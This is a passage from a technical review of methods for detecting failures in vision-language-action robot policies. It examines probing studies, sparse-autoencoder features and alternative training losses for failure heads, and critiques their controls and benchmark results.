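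The experiments can't show how many of the remaining misses are shared blind spots. Every competing method uses the VLA's features or its actions, so all of them depend on how that one model represents the scene. Gu and colleagues did not train a head on an unrelated encoder given the same images, and they did not report detection rates by type of failure.

The SAFE paper tested only manipulation tasks and left open whether a detector would carry over from one robot body to another or from simulation to the real world. It also used only the VLA's last layer and left combining several layers to future work. The last layer may not be the best source of scene details, because it mainly serves to produce the next action. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, instead placed a linear probe on layer 16 of OpenVLA and blocked part of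 the camera's view. Within failed rollouts, the probe picked out the steps shortly before failure with a ROC-AUC of 97%. The figure fell to 69% when they applied the same probe to rollouts with a shaking camera.

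## Three probing studies of what frozen features know about success and failure

SAFE's results left open how much of the useful signal comes from the policy and how much any good image encoder would supply. Three studies from 2026 get closer to an answer by probing frozen features and adding controls, such as an encoder that never trained on robot data or a network with random weights. A linear probe is so simple that if it succeeds on new data, the features held the information in an accessible form. The controls are needed because the probe's success does not show that the policy's training put the information there.

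### Predicting success from single frames

Zhang and colleagues collected 1,400 successful and failed trajectories, totaling 311,719 frames, on LIBERO-Goal, a suite of ten simulated tasks that share one scene. The tasks include opening a drawer, pushing a plate and putting a bottle on a wine rack. As before, the probe's target $v_t$ is $0.99^{\,T-1-t}$ at step $t$ of a success lasting $T$ steps and 0 throughout a failure. The target is therefore about 0.61 for a frame 50 steps before success and about 0.22 for one 150 steps before.

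The probe is a ridge regression. It predicts $\hat v_t = w^\top \tilde\phi_t + b$, where $\tilde\phi_t$ is the feature vector after each feature has been rescaled to a common range of variation, and it chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimize

$$\sum_t (v_t - \hat v_t)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2 .$$

The second term penalizes large weights. Without it, a probe with thousands of inputs could fit accidents of the training frames. Zhang and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by cross-validation and measured the result by

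$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (v_t - \hat v_t)^2}{\sum_t (v_t - \bar v)^2},$$

where $\bar v$ is the mean target. A perfect probe has an $R^2$ of 1, and one that always predicts the mean has an $R^2$ of 0. A negative value means that the probe does worse than the mean.

They split the data in two ways. The split by demonstration holds out whole trajectories but keeps every task in the training set. The split by task holds out all trajectories of some tasks, which tests the probe on tasks that are not in the training set. The table gives each model's best layer for each split.

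| Features | $R^2$, seen tasks | $R^2$, unseen tasks | Best part for unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 0.738 | 0.551 | vision encoder |
| OpenVLA | 0.755 | 0.549 | vision encoders |
| DINOv2 | 0.690 | 0.510 | – |
| CLIP | 0.675 | 0.510 | – |
| Random projection | 0.557 | 0.392 | – |
| Robot's own joint and gripper state | 0.201 | 0.111 | – |
| $\pi_0$ | 0.304 | 0.070 | vision encoder |

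DINOv2 and CLIP are general-purpose image encoders. DINOv2 learned from images alone and CLIP from images with captions. Neither trained on robot actions, yet both come within about 0.04 of the best VLAs on unseen tasks. The random projection, an untrained linear map with fixed random weights, reaches 0.392. So the probe can achieve most of its performance on unseen tasks with untrained features. General image training adds about 0.12, and the best VLAs add another 0.04.

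Even that last 0.04 may not come from robot training. OpenVLA's vision backbone contains SigLIP as well as DINOv2, so a fair test would compare it with the same pair of encoders before any training on robot data. The VLA results are also the best of several layers, while DINOv2 and CLIP had one entry each. On seen tasks, the gap between OpenVLA and DINOv2 is wider, at about 0.065, and the best OpenVLA features come from layer 7 of the language model.

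The features of $\pi_{0.5}$ and OpenVLA that do best on unseen tasks come from their vision parts, which don't receive the instruction. This is not a rule, since two other VLAs in the comparison did best there with language-model layers. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* reports that on LIBERO-Goal all of the success of $\pi_{0.5}$ depends on the instruction, because the policy fails when given another task's instruction in the same scene. A probe without access to the instruction can't check whether the robot is doing what the user asked. It must rely on signs of success or failure that don't depend on the goal, such as an object held firmly in the gripper or an arm in an odd position. That is close to the mundane explanation for SAFE's failure zone.

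The comparison is mildly reassuring about shared blind spots. If robot training had erased much of the information about success that a general encoder keeps, the VLAs would score below DINOv2, and most don't. However, an average over 300,000 frames can't show whether the encoders make errors on the same frames. Zhang and colleagues don't report a probe on the features of $\pi_{0.5}$ and DINOv2 together, which would help because a clear gain over either one alone would mean that DINOv2 supplies information $\pi_{0.5}$ lacks.

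The odd result is the 0.070 for $\pi_0$. A fault in extracting the features, or a checkpoint that did not suit these images, seems at least as likely as the cause Zhang and colleagues suggest, which is that the features are so specialized for producing actions that they lose information about the outcome. Their explanation is hard to accept because the 0.070 comes from the vision encoder, the part furthest from the actions, and a trained encoder would have to discard far more of the image than a random map does. SAFE also reached a ROC-AUC of 73.3% on unseen tasks using the last layer of $\pi_0$, which is as close to the actions as a head can get.

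Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) also report evidence of a usable signal near the actions. In *FailPatch*, they trained linear probes on frozen $\pi_{0.5}$ to separate action chunks before failure onset from those after it. The hidden states just before the action output did best, with a ROC-AUC of 83% and a balanced accuracy of 74%, ahead of both the visual features and the predicted actions. All chunks of a rollout stayed on the same side of the split, and probes trained on shuffled labels performed near chance. Their target differs from that of Zhang and colleagues, which may explain why a different part of the network did best. The policy's intended movement often reveals a failure that has already begun, whereas closeness to success is visible mainly in the scene.

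Transfer to unseen tasks also looks much weaker outside LIBERO-Goal. On CALVIN-D, another simulated benchmark, OpenVLA's $R^2$ falls from 0.301 on seen tasks to 0.039 on unseen ones. On RoboTwin, which simulates a two-armed robot, the $R^2$ for the vision features of $\pi_{0.5}$ falls from 0.872 to −0.853, which means the squared error on unseen tasks is almost twice that of always predicting the mean. The rank correlation is also only 0.11, so the negative $R^2$ isn't due only to a constant offset between tasks, which would preserve the order of the frames. Zhang and colleagues accordingly don't claim robust transfer across tasks. The 0.55 on LIBERO-Goal probably depends heavily on the shared scene, in which an unseen task involves familiar objects in familiar places.

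### Pairs matched by task and time

A high $R^2$ can come from shortcuts. Zhang and colleagues checked two, task identity and timing, by fitting the same kind of probe to each. Task identity gave an $R^2$ of about 0, and the two timing measures, progress and time-to-go, both gave 0.03. They conclude that tracking time could not have produced their results. But they define progress as $t/T$ and time-to-go as $(T-t)/T$, which is one minus progress. A linear probe must score the same on both, so they amount to a single baseline.

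The fraction $t/T$ divides the current step by the trajectory's final length, so it doesn't show how many steps have passed. A plain step count would help predict failure. Most successful trajectories on LIBERO-Goal finish in under 150 steps, and the limit is 300. The average trajectory in the data has about 223 frames, so the failures must be much longer than most successes, and a frame from step 200 almost certainly belongs to a failure. But $t/T$ is 0.5 both at step 150 of a 300-step failure and at step 60 of a 120-step success.

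The matched-pair test solves this problem by comparing two frames from the same task and timestep whose targets differ by at least 0.20. It checks whether the probe gives the higher score to the frame with the higher target. For example, at step 80 of the push-plate task, one trajectory may be 20 steps from success, with a target of 0.82, and another may go on to fail, with a target of 0. A probe that had learned to use only the task and the number of elapsed steps would get half of the pairs right.

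The main $\pi_{0.5}$ probe ordered 94.2% of 4,605 pairs correctly. Across ten probes, with two layers and two sets of targets and seeds, the mean was 92.2% and the lowest was 89.6%. This is strong evidence that the features contain more than the task and the time. The label-shuffle control, at 49.7%, is weaker evidence than it seems, because randomly swapping which frame of a pair counts as better brings any probe to about 50%, whether or not it has learned something real. Refitting the probe on shuffled training labels would have been a better check.

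The 92% may partly reflect how well the probe judges progress, because a pair need not contain a failure. Two successful trajectories that are 20 and 60 steps from their ends have targets of 0.82 and 0.55, so they qualify, and the probe can order them by judging which robot is closer to finishing. Zhang and colleagues don't separate these pairs from those of a success and a failure. The pairs also come from only three tasks, and the description of the test doesn't say that the trajectories were held out from training.

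They also list a third shortcut, coarse visual differences between successful and failed rollouts, which matching by task and time does not remove. The random projection's 0.392 suggests that such differences could account for a good part of the signal. The study gives matched-pair results only for $\pi_{0.5}$. Running the same pairs through DINOv2 and the random projection would show how much of the 92% depends on using a VLA.

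An experiment with swapped instructions shows more clearly what the probe lacks. Zhang and colleagues kept the image fixed, replaced the instruction with one from another task and measured the change in the probe's score. With vision features, the score did not change in any of the 14,080 pairs, as expected. With the final features of the vision-language model, the score did change, but the correct instruction scored higher in only 53.7% of pairs. It scored higher 91% of the time on the wine-rack task and only 9% of the time on the top-drawer task. On the top-drawer task, the correct instruction scored an average of 1.40 lower than the replacement, although the targets only range from 0 to 1.

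The probe therefore responds to the instruction but doesn't use it to determine whether the scene fits the goal. Each instruction seems to shift the score by its own amount. This does little harm on a seen task, because the shift is the same for every frame. But such a predictor has no obvious way to detect that a policy has completed the wrong task.

### Choosing among sixteen action chunks

The same probe also helped $\pi_{0.5}$ choose its actions. At each decision, Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 action chunks from the policy and kept the first five actions of each. They ran each five-action sequence in the simulator from the same saved state, and the probe scored the final frame. If any sequences completed the task, the selector chose the one with the highest probe score from among them. Otherwise, it put the probe score and the simulator's reward on a common scale, added them, and chose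 the sequence with the highest total.

They tested this on three tasks where the policy usually fails. "Greedy" means the robot follows the policy's normal output, and "random" means it follows one of the 16 samples, picked at random.

| Task | Episodes per method | Greedy | Random | Probe-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push plate | 300 | 26.7% | 33.7% | 44.3% |
| Wine rack | 300 | 35.7% | 36.0% | 44.0% |
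| Open middle drawer | 150 | 38.7% | 37.3% | 39.3% |

On push-plate, random sampling alone accounts for seven of the nearly 18 points gained over greedy decoding. The remaining 10.7 points are the better estimate of what selection adds, and they are statistically significant ($p = 0.003$). Results on the drawer task hardly change, perhaps because none of the 16 samples would have solved the policy's difficulty well.

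The probe may not account for all of this, because the selection rule also uses the simulator's success signal and reward. With the success signal alone, the selector would find a successful sequence whenever one lay within five actions. The reward could also help earlier if it measures partial progress. If it is given only on success, it is the same for all unsuccessful candidates, and the choice among them depends on the probe. The study does not include a run with success and reward but no probe, which would have shown how much the probe adds.

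The method also needs a simulator. The probe has no action input, so it can compare actions only by scoring where each one leads in simulation. A real robot can't try 16 movements and undo the ones it rejects. Even in simulation, a push-plate episode took 482 seconds with probe-guided selection, compared with 22 seconds with greedy decoding. Zhang and colleagues describe the selector as a diagnostic tool. A scorer trained on its choices to use less compute raised success on the top drawer from 35 to 43 of 50 episodes, but did slightly worse than random choice on the middle drawer.

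### When something blocks the camera

Zhang and colleagues used clear images, whereas Mahato and Ren covered part of OpenVLA's view with a black rectangle. They left the simulated scene unchanged and recorded the policy's activations while its view was partly blocked. Across five LIBERO-10 tasks with 20 trials each, the policy succeeded in 57 of 100 episodes with a clear view and in 17 of 100 with the rectangle.

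At each step they recorded one activation vector from inside a layer as the model produced the last token of the action. The probe had to identify the steps shortly before a failure. They set the time of each failure with simple rules and did not check it by hand. The failure time was when the gripper closed near the wrong object, a held object fell, or the robot made almost no progress towards its target for 25 steps. If none of these happened, it was the end of the episode.

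Within failed episodes, the layer-16 probe distinguished the last 15 steps before failure from the other steps with a ROC-AUC of 97.2%. For comparison, Mahato and Ren jittered the image slightly and measured how much the policy's actions varied. This action disagreement had a ROC-AUC of 49.6%, which is about chance. The probe's area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) was only 35.2%. AUPRC averages the precision of the alarms over all levels of recall, and a random ranking would score the share of steps that are among the last 15 before failure.

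The two figures differ so much because steps just before a failure are rare. Suppose a failed episode lasts 500 steps. The 15-step window, counting both ends, contains 16 of them, or about 3%. A threshold that flags 14 of those 16 steps and 5% of the other 484, or about 24 steps, looks excellent on a ROC curve, but only 14 of the 38 flagged steps, or 37%, fall in the window. ROC-AUC doesn't reflect this imbalance because it uses rates computed within each class. An AUPRC of 35.2% is still far better than random if positives are about 3% of steps, but a robot that stopped at every flagged step would usually stop too early.

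The 97.2% probably overestimates how well the probe would do on new episodes. Mahato and Ren fitted and evaluated it on separate runs, but both runs used the same tasks, random seed and starting states. The visual disturbance also depended only on the seed, task, episode and timestep, so the second run can nearly repeat the first, and the probe may be matching moments from its training data. Mahato and Ren acknowledge this and call the result retrospective separability, not prediction. They also trained the probe on a 20-step window but evaluated it on a 15-step one.

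Results in their appendix suggest how much this repetition helps. In some runs, a warning from the probe replaced the policy's action with a dummy action for a few steps, so the episode no longer retraced the earlier one. The ROC-AUC at layer 16 fell to 81.5%. When the robot instead repeated its previous action during a warning, it fell to 74.0%. The interruptions may also have changed what a failure looks like, so the drop doesn't isolate the effect of memorization. The ROC-AUC also varies between layers, with 95.2% at layer 8, 80.1% at layer 10 and 97.2% at layer 16.

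Elapsed time is another possible shortcut. In episodes where no rule fired, the positive steps are the last ones before the time limit, so a probe could find them by detecting a late stage of the episode. Mahato and Ren did not compare the probe with a baseline that uses only the step number.

On unobstructed runs, the probe started an average of 3.32 warnings per episode. Much of this is due to the threshold, which was the 95th percentile of the step scores from those same runs, so about 5% of steps exceeded it however good the probe was. SAFE avoids this problem by calibrating on whole rollouts. Some of the warnings may also have been justified, since 43 of the 100 unobstructed episodes failed.

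The probe's success on blindness shows that the features still change in a recognizable way as an episode goes wrong, perhaps because the visible part of the arm stalls or strays, but not that they contain the hidden part of the scene. Neither base OpenVLA nor the probe can distinguish scenes that differ only behind the black rectangle until something visible changes, because the model has no second source of information about the scene. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* notes that its successor, OpenVLA-OFT, also receives a wrist camera and the robot's joint state.

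The main test also compares steps only within failed episodes, so it doesn't show whether the probe can separate the 83 occluded episodes that failed from the 17 that succeeded, which an operator would need to know. A simple check for a blocked camera would have raised an alarm at the first step of each of these episodes and been right 83% of the time. It would detect the blockage from the image itself, without relying on the policy to represent the hidden objects.

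### Splitting activations into named features

The probes described so far produce a score but don't explain it. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) proposed MIND, which splits the activations into named parts and builds the alarm from them. MIND aims to distinguish failures that look the same from the outside. For example, if a gripper closes short of a bowl, an observer can't tell whether the policy mislocated the bowl or issued the close command too early.

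A single activation rarely has a clear meaning, because a network represents more quantities than it has activations and spreads each quantity over many of them. MIND separates them with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a large set of directions $u_i$ and rebuilds each activation vector $x$ from a few of them:

$$\hat x = b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} \alpha_i(x)\, u_i, \qquad \alpha_i(x) \ge 0 .$$

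Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total activity,

$$\lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i \alpha_i(x),$$

which drives most of the $\alpha_i$ to zero. The labels play no part in this. At layer 20 of OpenVLA, each activation vector has 4,096 numbers and the autoencoder has 16,384 directions, of which about 50 are active at once. On the LIBERO-Spatial suite, they leave about 22% of the variation in the activations unexplained at new starting states. A detail in that 22% is lost to MIND even if the policy represents it.

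MIND encodes every token separately, including the image patches, the words and the positions where the model produces its actions. Ahmed and colleagues report that earlier work averaged all the tokens in a frame before fitting the autoencoder and found mostly memorized features, which responded to a narrow set of scenes. They believe the averaging caused this.

To name the sparse features, they fixed a list of concepts in advance. Some describe the state, such as "bowl grasped", and others describe a decision, such as "gripper closing next". The simulator labels every frame with the concepts that are true. A feature can be named after a concept if it fires at least 50 times, the concept is true in at least 90% of the cases where the feature fires, and the feature fires in at least 5% of the cases where the concept is true (the recall). If several concepts qualify, the one with the highest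 recall is used. The name must then pass the same test on held-out episodes, where the feature must fire in at least five episodes, with no more than half of its firings in any one episode.

This rule allows few false firings but many misses. A feature named "bowl grasped" may stay off in 95% of the frames where the robot is holding the bowl. Yet MIND's written diagnosis treats a concept as something the policy did not represent if none of the concept's features fired. That inference is stronger when several features share a name, because all of them must stay off. But on a real robot running $\pi_{0.5}$, a linear probe could read every concept on the list with high accuracy, while the autoencoder yielded reliable names for only some of them. A named feature's failure to fire is therefore weak evidence that the policy did not represent the concept.

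Ahmed and colleagues also tested whether the policy uses the features by holding one decision feature at 1.5 times its highest recorded value while OpenVLA controlled the arm. For 12 of 14 motion concepts, the share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%, while random directions of the same size had little effect. In $\pi_{0.5}$ the arm moved along the named axis but in the opposite direction, and supervised probes showed the same reversal, so a direction that predicts an action well does not always produce it.

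### What an untrained network can do

With 16,384 features, names could fit some of them by chance, so Ahmed and colleagues repeated the whole procedure on a copy of OpenVLA with random weights. None of the copy's features had a name that held on new episodes, and 84% were never used. In the trained model, 15 to 31 decision features and 13 to 28 state features kept their names, depending on the suite. The names therefore depend on what the model learned in training.

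A second control used linear probes in place of the autoencoder. In the trained $\pi_{0.5}$ on the real robot's stove task, the probes detected the concepts with a median ROC-AUC above 99% from both the action expert and the vision-language backbone. In an untrained copy, the score fell to 51% for the action expert but only to 87% for the backbone. The backbone receives the image and the robot's joint readings directly, and random weights scramble this information without destroying it.

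This matches the random projection result in the study by Zhang and colleagues. A probe on a backbone can do well largely because the backbone passes on its input, so a high score there is weak evidence of what the policy understands. It does show that the information is still available, and a failure predictor needs nothing more. In the action expert, by contrast, almost all of the difference came from training.

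### Alarms from named features, and the clock

MIND's alarm is a linear model. Its inputs for each named feature are whether the feature is on, how often it has been on over the last 4, 16 and 64 frames, and how often it has recently switched on and off. Its positive examples are frames after failure onset, so the earlier frames of a failed rollout are not labeled as failure. Onset is the last time the robot dropped the object or the step by which 90% of successful rollouts had reached the stage that the failed rollout never reached, whichever comes first.

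Ahmed and colleagues also trained the same kind of alarm on the full activations, and it performed about as well as the alarm restricted to named features. On $\pi_{0.5}$ in simulation, the ROC-AUC was 99.1% with the named features and 98.8% with the full activations. At their thresholds, the named-feature alarm caught 99% of failures with 3% false alarms, and the full-activation alarm caught 95% with 6%. On OpenVLA, the named features reached 100%, 89% and 92% on three LIBERO suites, and the full activations reached 100%, 91% and 92%.

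As with SAFE, elapsed time alone could produce scores like these. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, a count of the policy's replans was enough to reach a ROC-AUC of 99.9% on one altered LIBERO suite. On the same suite, four detectors that needed no failure labels scored only between 51% and 60% when limited to the first five replans. MIND does not receive the step number, but its running averages can still reflect how long an attempt has been stuck.

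Ahmed and colleagues tested this with a rule that sounds an alarm once an attempt has run longer than 95% of successful attempts. They compared how many steps each method took to respond after the failure began.

| Policy and tasks | Elapsed-time rule, median delay | MIND, median delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Spatial | 49 steps | 17 steps |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Object | 148 steps | 28 steps |
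| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | 69 steps | 25 steps |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, LIBERO | 158 steps | 10 steps |

The comparison is reasonably fair, since the rule would raise about 5% false alarms by design and MIND's rates were similar. It shows that MIND's alarms respond to something that happens well before the attempt becomes unusually long. It doesn't show that MIND would beat the rule on ROC-AUC, because the rule wasn't tested on that measure and might have done just as well. The delays also show that MIND usually detects a failure after it has begun, which can still be useful for stopping the robot but isn't advance warning.

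On a third policy, LingBot-VLA, they did control the ROC-AUC for length by scoring only the first six or eight frames that the policy processed, so the length of an attempt could not help predict its outcome. MIND's ROC-AUC then dropped to 72% on pressing a bell and 58% on lifting a pot with two arms. Part of this drop comes from removing length as a cue, and part from excluding the frames in which many attempts failed. In the pot task, 58 of the 91 failed attempts went wrong only after both arms had grasped the pot, which was later than the scored frames.

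The written diagnoses were less successful than the alarms. A language model wrote them from the record of named features and identified the right type of failure in 15 of 48 cases on OpenVLA. A simple mechanical rule applied to the same record did about as well. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the list of concepts, which doesn't cover the stages that distinguish one kind of failure from another.

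On the real robot, the main alarm reached a ROC-AUC of 70% when the robot placed a pot and its lid on a stove, and 60% when it stacked cups. With only 19 and 22 attempts, both scores are compatible with chance. An operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, so only 9–14% of its frames showed the failure, compared with 64–66% in the OpenVLA simulations. When Ahmed and colleagues cut the simulated data to as few episodes as the robot had, the median ROC-AUC stayed between 86% and 100%. This suggests that the short recordings of failure lowered the real-robot scores more than the small number of attempts did. It also means that the high scores in simulation partly reflect long stretches in which the robot had already failed.

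On the cup task, the best alarm detected all six failures at the second cup but missed all four at the first. According to Ahmed and colleagues, those four ended before the robot reached any state the alarm had learned. Yet linear probes could read the task's concepts from the same layer with a median ROC-AUC of 99.2%, so the misses probably stemmed more from the failure examples in the training data than from what the features contained.

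## Training the head when only the final outcome is known

Ahmed and colleagues could train MIND's alarm on frames after failure onset because their simulator tracked each stage of a task. Most training sets record only how each rollout ended, and SAFE labels every step with that outcome, including those before anything has gone wrong. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) estimated how many steps this affects by having GPT-5.2, a multimodal model, mark failure onset in videos of failed LIBERO-10 rollouts. On average, onset came 40% of the way through for OpenVLA and 48% for $\pi_0$. Four researchers agreed with the model in 90.7% of their ratings, but seeing its answer before giving their own may have raised agreement.

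The early labels are errors if the score should show whether the robot is failing now, but valid though noisy if it should forecast the outcome. Suppose 100 rollouts pass through a state in which the gripper holds a pot firmly, and 20 of them later fail. Copying the outcomes gives this state 20 ones and 80 zeros, and their average, 0.2, is the correct forecast. But with about 200 training rollouts, very few share a state, so the head can memorize individual outcomes instead of learning the average.

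Four studies from 2026 propose different fixes for this. One failed rollout of eight steps can illustrate them all. A robot carries a pot towards a stove, drops it at step 5 and stands still until time runs out. SAFE gives all eight steps the label 1.

### Learning from the next prediction

Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, keep the forecast as the goal but make its targets less noisy. They judge a forecast by its Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. Let $Y$ be 1 if the rollout fails and 0 if it succeeds, let $h_t$ be everything the head has received by step $t$, and let $p_t$ be the true probability of failure given $h_t$. (They predict success instead, but swapping the two doesn't change the squared errors.) For any score $s$,

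$$\mathbb{E}\big[(s-Y)^2 \mid h_t\big] = (s-p_t)^2 + p_t(1-p_t),$$

which is smallest at $s = p_t$. The best score is therefore the probability that this policy will fail from here on. A safety critic estimates the same quantity when its discount factor is 1.

The probability now must also equal the average of what it will be one step later, $p_t = \mathbb{E}[p_{t+1} \mid h_t]$. If the next prediction is accurate, it can therefore replace the final outcome as the target. This gives the temporal-difference loss

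$$L = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} (s_t - \bar s_{t+1})^2 + (s_T - Y)^2,$$

where $\bar s$ comes from an older copy of the head. Training updates this copy only now and then, so that the head doesn't chase its own changing output.

Suppose the older copy scores the pot rollout 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9. The targets are then 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 1. Each target is the older copy's score for the next step, except the last, which comes from the label. Step 4, just before the drop, gets a target of 0.7, but a similar step gets a low target in rollouts where the robot keeps its grip, so the head learns a value in between. Early in training, the targets for the first steps contain almost no information about the outcome. Repeated updates spread that information from the last step back to earlier ones, as in training a critic.

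Calibration here means that of all the steps scored 0.3, 30% belong to rollouts that fail. Conformal calibration only sets an alarm threshold and does not require this. A head that always outputs the policy's average failure rate is perfectly calibrated but useless. The Brier score also penalizes such a head, because it is the sum of the calibration error and a term that shrinks only when the scores separate failures from successes. For example, if half of the rollouts fail, a constant score of 0.5 gives a Brier score of 0.25.

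The table shows results for SAFE's LSTM trained with its usual cross-entropy loss (before the arrow) and with the temporal-difference loss (after it), averaged over 21 splits of the tasks. Lower Brier scores are better. UniVLA is another VLA that outputs actions as tokens.

| Policy and tasks | Brier score, unseen | ROC-AUC, seen | ROC-AUC, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.255 → 0.218 | 72.3 → 71.7 | 69.0 → 65.1 |
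| UniVLA, LIBERO | 0.162 → 0.100 | 74.5 → 73.8 | 68.1 → 64.3 |
| $\pi_0$-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 0.148 → 0.163 | 91.3 → 92.0 | 85.9 → 85.5 |
| $\pi_0$, LIBERO-10 | 0.172 → 0.097 | 80.0 → 88.7 | 65.0 → 82.9 |
| OpenVLA, real WidowX | 0.213 → 0.153 | 76.0 → 84.0 | 70.0 → 70.8 |
| $\pi_0$-FAST, real Franka | 0.288 → 0.215 | 70.9 → 79.9 | 56.7 → 68.4 |

The temporal-difference head's most convincing result is on Franka, where half the rollouts are failures. On unseen tasks there, a constant score of 0.5 would get a better Brier score than the cross-entropy head, and the temporal-difference head beats both. Elsewhere it usually improves the Brier score, but it raises ROC-AUC on unseen tasks in only three of the six settings.

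On LIBERO, elapsed time may contribute to this mismatch. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues compare Brier scores at equal fractions of each rollout's length. Failed rollouts are usually longer than successful ones, so the same fraction falls at a later step in a failure, and a head that uses elapsed time can improve its Brier score. For ROC-AUC, they cut rollouts to equal length, as SAFE does, which removes this advantage.

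With the MLP, the new loss gave lower ROC-AUC on unseen tasks than cross-entropy in all six settings, possibly because the MLP receives only the current features. The equation for $p_t$ holds when the head has the whole history. The MLP's next prediction can miss information that the current features contain, such as a slip that the next image hides, and this makes it a biased target for the current prediction. The LSTM can retain information about the slip from earlier steps.

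Francis-Meretzki and colleagues also used the score to choose between actions, which is the usual purpose of a critic. At each step, they sampled ten actions from OpenVLA, simulated each one and picked the one with the best predicted outcome. On three unseen LIBERO-10 tasks, success rose from about 42% to 55% with the temporal-difference loss and to 50% with cross-entropy. The head in this experiment received only the policy's action probabilities. The same inputs gave a ROC-AUC of 72.7% on unseen LIBERO-10 tasks, compared with at most 69.5% for their heads on OpenVLA's hidden features, so extra detail in the features doesn't necessarily help a head on new tasks.

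### Searching for the worst moment

Hide-and-Seek, the detector by Park and colleagues, assumes only that a failed rollout contains at least one bad moment. This is an old idea in machine learning, known as multiple instance learning, in which a label applies to a bag of examples and the model has to find the ones responsible. For each pair of a failed and a successful rollout, the main loss compares their highest scores:

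$$L_{\text{inter}} = \max\Big(0,\; m - \max_t s_t^{\text{fail}} + \max_t s_t^{\text{succ}}\Big).$$

The margin $m$ is 1, so the loss reaches zero only when the failed rollout's highest score is 1 and every score in the successful rollout is 0. Each update applies the loss to only the highest-scoring step in each rollout. As the peaks move during training, the loss applies to other steps.

After 50 passes through the data, training adds a second loss. It treats the sharpest rise in a failed rollout's score as the onset of failure and penalizes the head unless the average score from then on exceeds the earlier average by a margin of 0.2 to 0.5, depending on the policy. If the pot rollout scores 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.7, the main loss raises the 0.9 at step 7. The sharpest rise is at step 5, and the average score is 0.15 before that step and 0.775 from it onwards, so the gap already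 exceeds the margin and the second loss is zero. Neither loss pushes the scores at steps 1 to 4 towards 1. An LSTM takes the features as averages over windows of four to eight steps.

The next table gives balanced accuracy (%) on seen and then unseen tasks, averaged over three target false-alarm rates from 15% to 25%. VLABench is another simulated benchmark. The last two rows are from a real xArm 6 robot, with four tasks in each suite.

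| Policy and tasks | Mahalanobis distance | Cosine distance | SAFE-MLP | Hide-and-Seek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 67.0 / 51.3 | 75.8 / 63.9 | 82.3 / 77.5 | 85.2 / 83.4 |
| $\pi_0$, LIBERO-10 | 78.8 / 63.4 | 58.0 / 62.3 | 87.0 / 80.1 | 88.5 / 89.2 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, VLABench | 63.7 / 61.1 | 53.5 / 70.4 | 78.8 / 64.1 | 85.6 / 71.3 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, xArm cubes | 68.3 / 68.1 | 67.4 / 65.8 | 99.2 / 79.7 | 96.6 / 91.4 |
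| $\pi_{0.5}$, xArm kitchen | 77.9 / 63.0 | 69.3 / 64.4 | 78.4 / 87.8 | 96.8 / 97.2 |

Hide-and-Seek beats SAFE-MLP on unseen tasks in all five settings, with a 7.2-point lead on VLABench. On OpenVLA, Mahalanobis distance scores 67.0% on seen tasks but 51.3%, almost chance, on unseen ones, so closeness to stored failures measured this way hardly transfers. But cosine distance, which needs no trained network, reaches 70.4% on unseen VLABench tasks, nearly matching Hide-and-Seek. In the robot experiments, an unseen task has only 40 rollouts, about 15 of them failures, so missing one more failure lowers balanced accuracy by about three points.

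The advantage over SAFE-MLP seems to come from the loss and the head's memory together. When Park and colleagues replaced their LSTM with an MLP, balanced accuracy averaged over seen and unseen tasks fell to 76.5% on OpenVLA and 74.3% on $\pi_0$, both below SAFE-MLP. SAFE-LSTM, which has a memory but is trained with the outcome copied to every step, also does worse than SAFE-MLP. Park and colleagues' LSTM, trained with the main loss alone, beats SAFE-MLP by two to three points. This loss directly trains the highest score in a rollout, which largely determines whether an alarm ever sounds. Part of the gain may come from this match between training and use, whether or not the head finds the true onset.

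Park and colleagues' method also beat the same setup trained on copied outcomes by about 19 points. But that control was weak, scoring about 65% on OpenVLA compared with about 80% for SAFE-MLP, which also copies outcomes.

### Pseudo-labels from actions, then a few human ones

FailureSpot spends some human effort on the missing labels. It first derives pseudo-labels from the policy's actions, without anyone watching a video. At each step, it measures how far the new action chunk departs from the part of the previous chunk that it overlaps, how large the actions in the whole chunk are and how large the executed ones are. It adds these values and their moving averages, with weights, and rescales the sum to lie between 0 and 1. A head trained on these pseudo-labels then selects rollouts for people to label. For a score $p$, its uncertainty is the entropy

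$$H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p),$$

which is highest at 0.5. The rollouts with the highest average entropy go to annotators, who mark where the robot first clearly deviates from the task and, if it recovers, when.

The pot rollout might get pseudo-labels of 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, since the arm jerks at the drop and then stands still. If the rollout is selected, annotators change its labels to 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1. They also label a drop in a successful rollout as failure until the robot recovers. Outcome labels cannot show such temporary failures.

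The example shows a flaw in the pseudo-labels. Flailing and freezing are both signs of trouble, but a positively weighted sum of sizes and inconsistencies rises when the arm flails and falls when it freezes. The results fit this. *FailureSpot* reports much the same failures as SAFE, with $\pi_0$-FAST flailing and OpenVLA freezing, and adds that $\pi_0$ tends to repeat failed grasps. On unseen rollouts, an MLP trained only on the pseudo-labels reached a ROC-AUC of 73.7% for $\pi_0$-FAST, but 38.2% for OpenVLA and 30.4% for $\pi_0$. The last two scores are well below chance, which means the MLP tended to rank failures as safer than successes.

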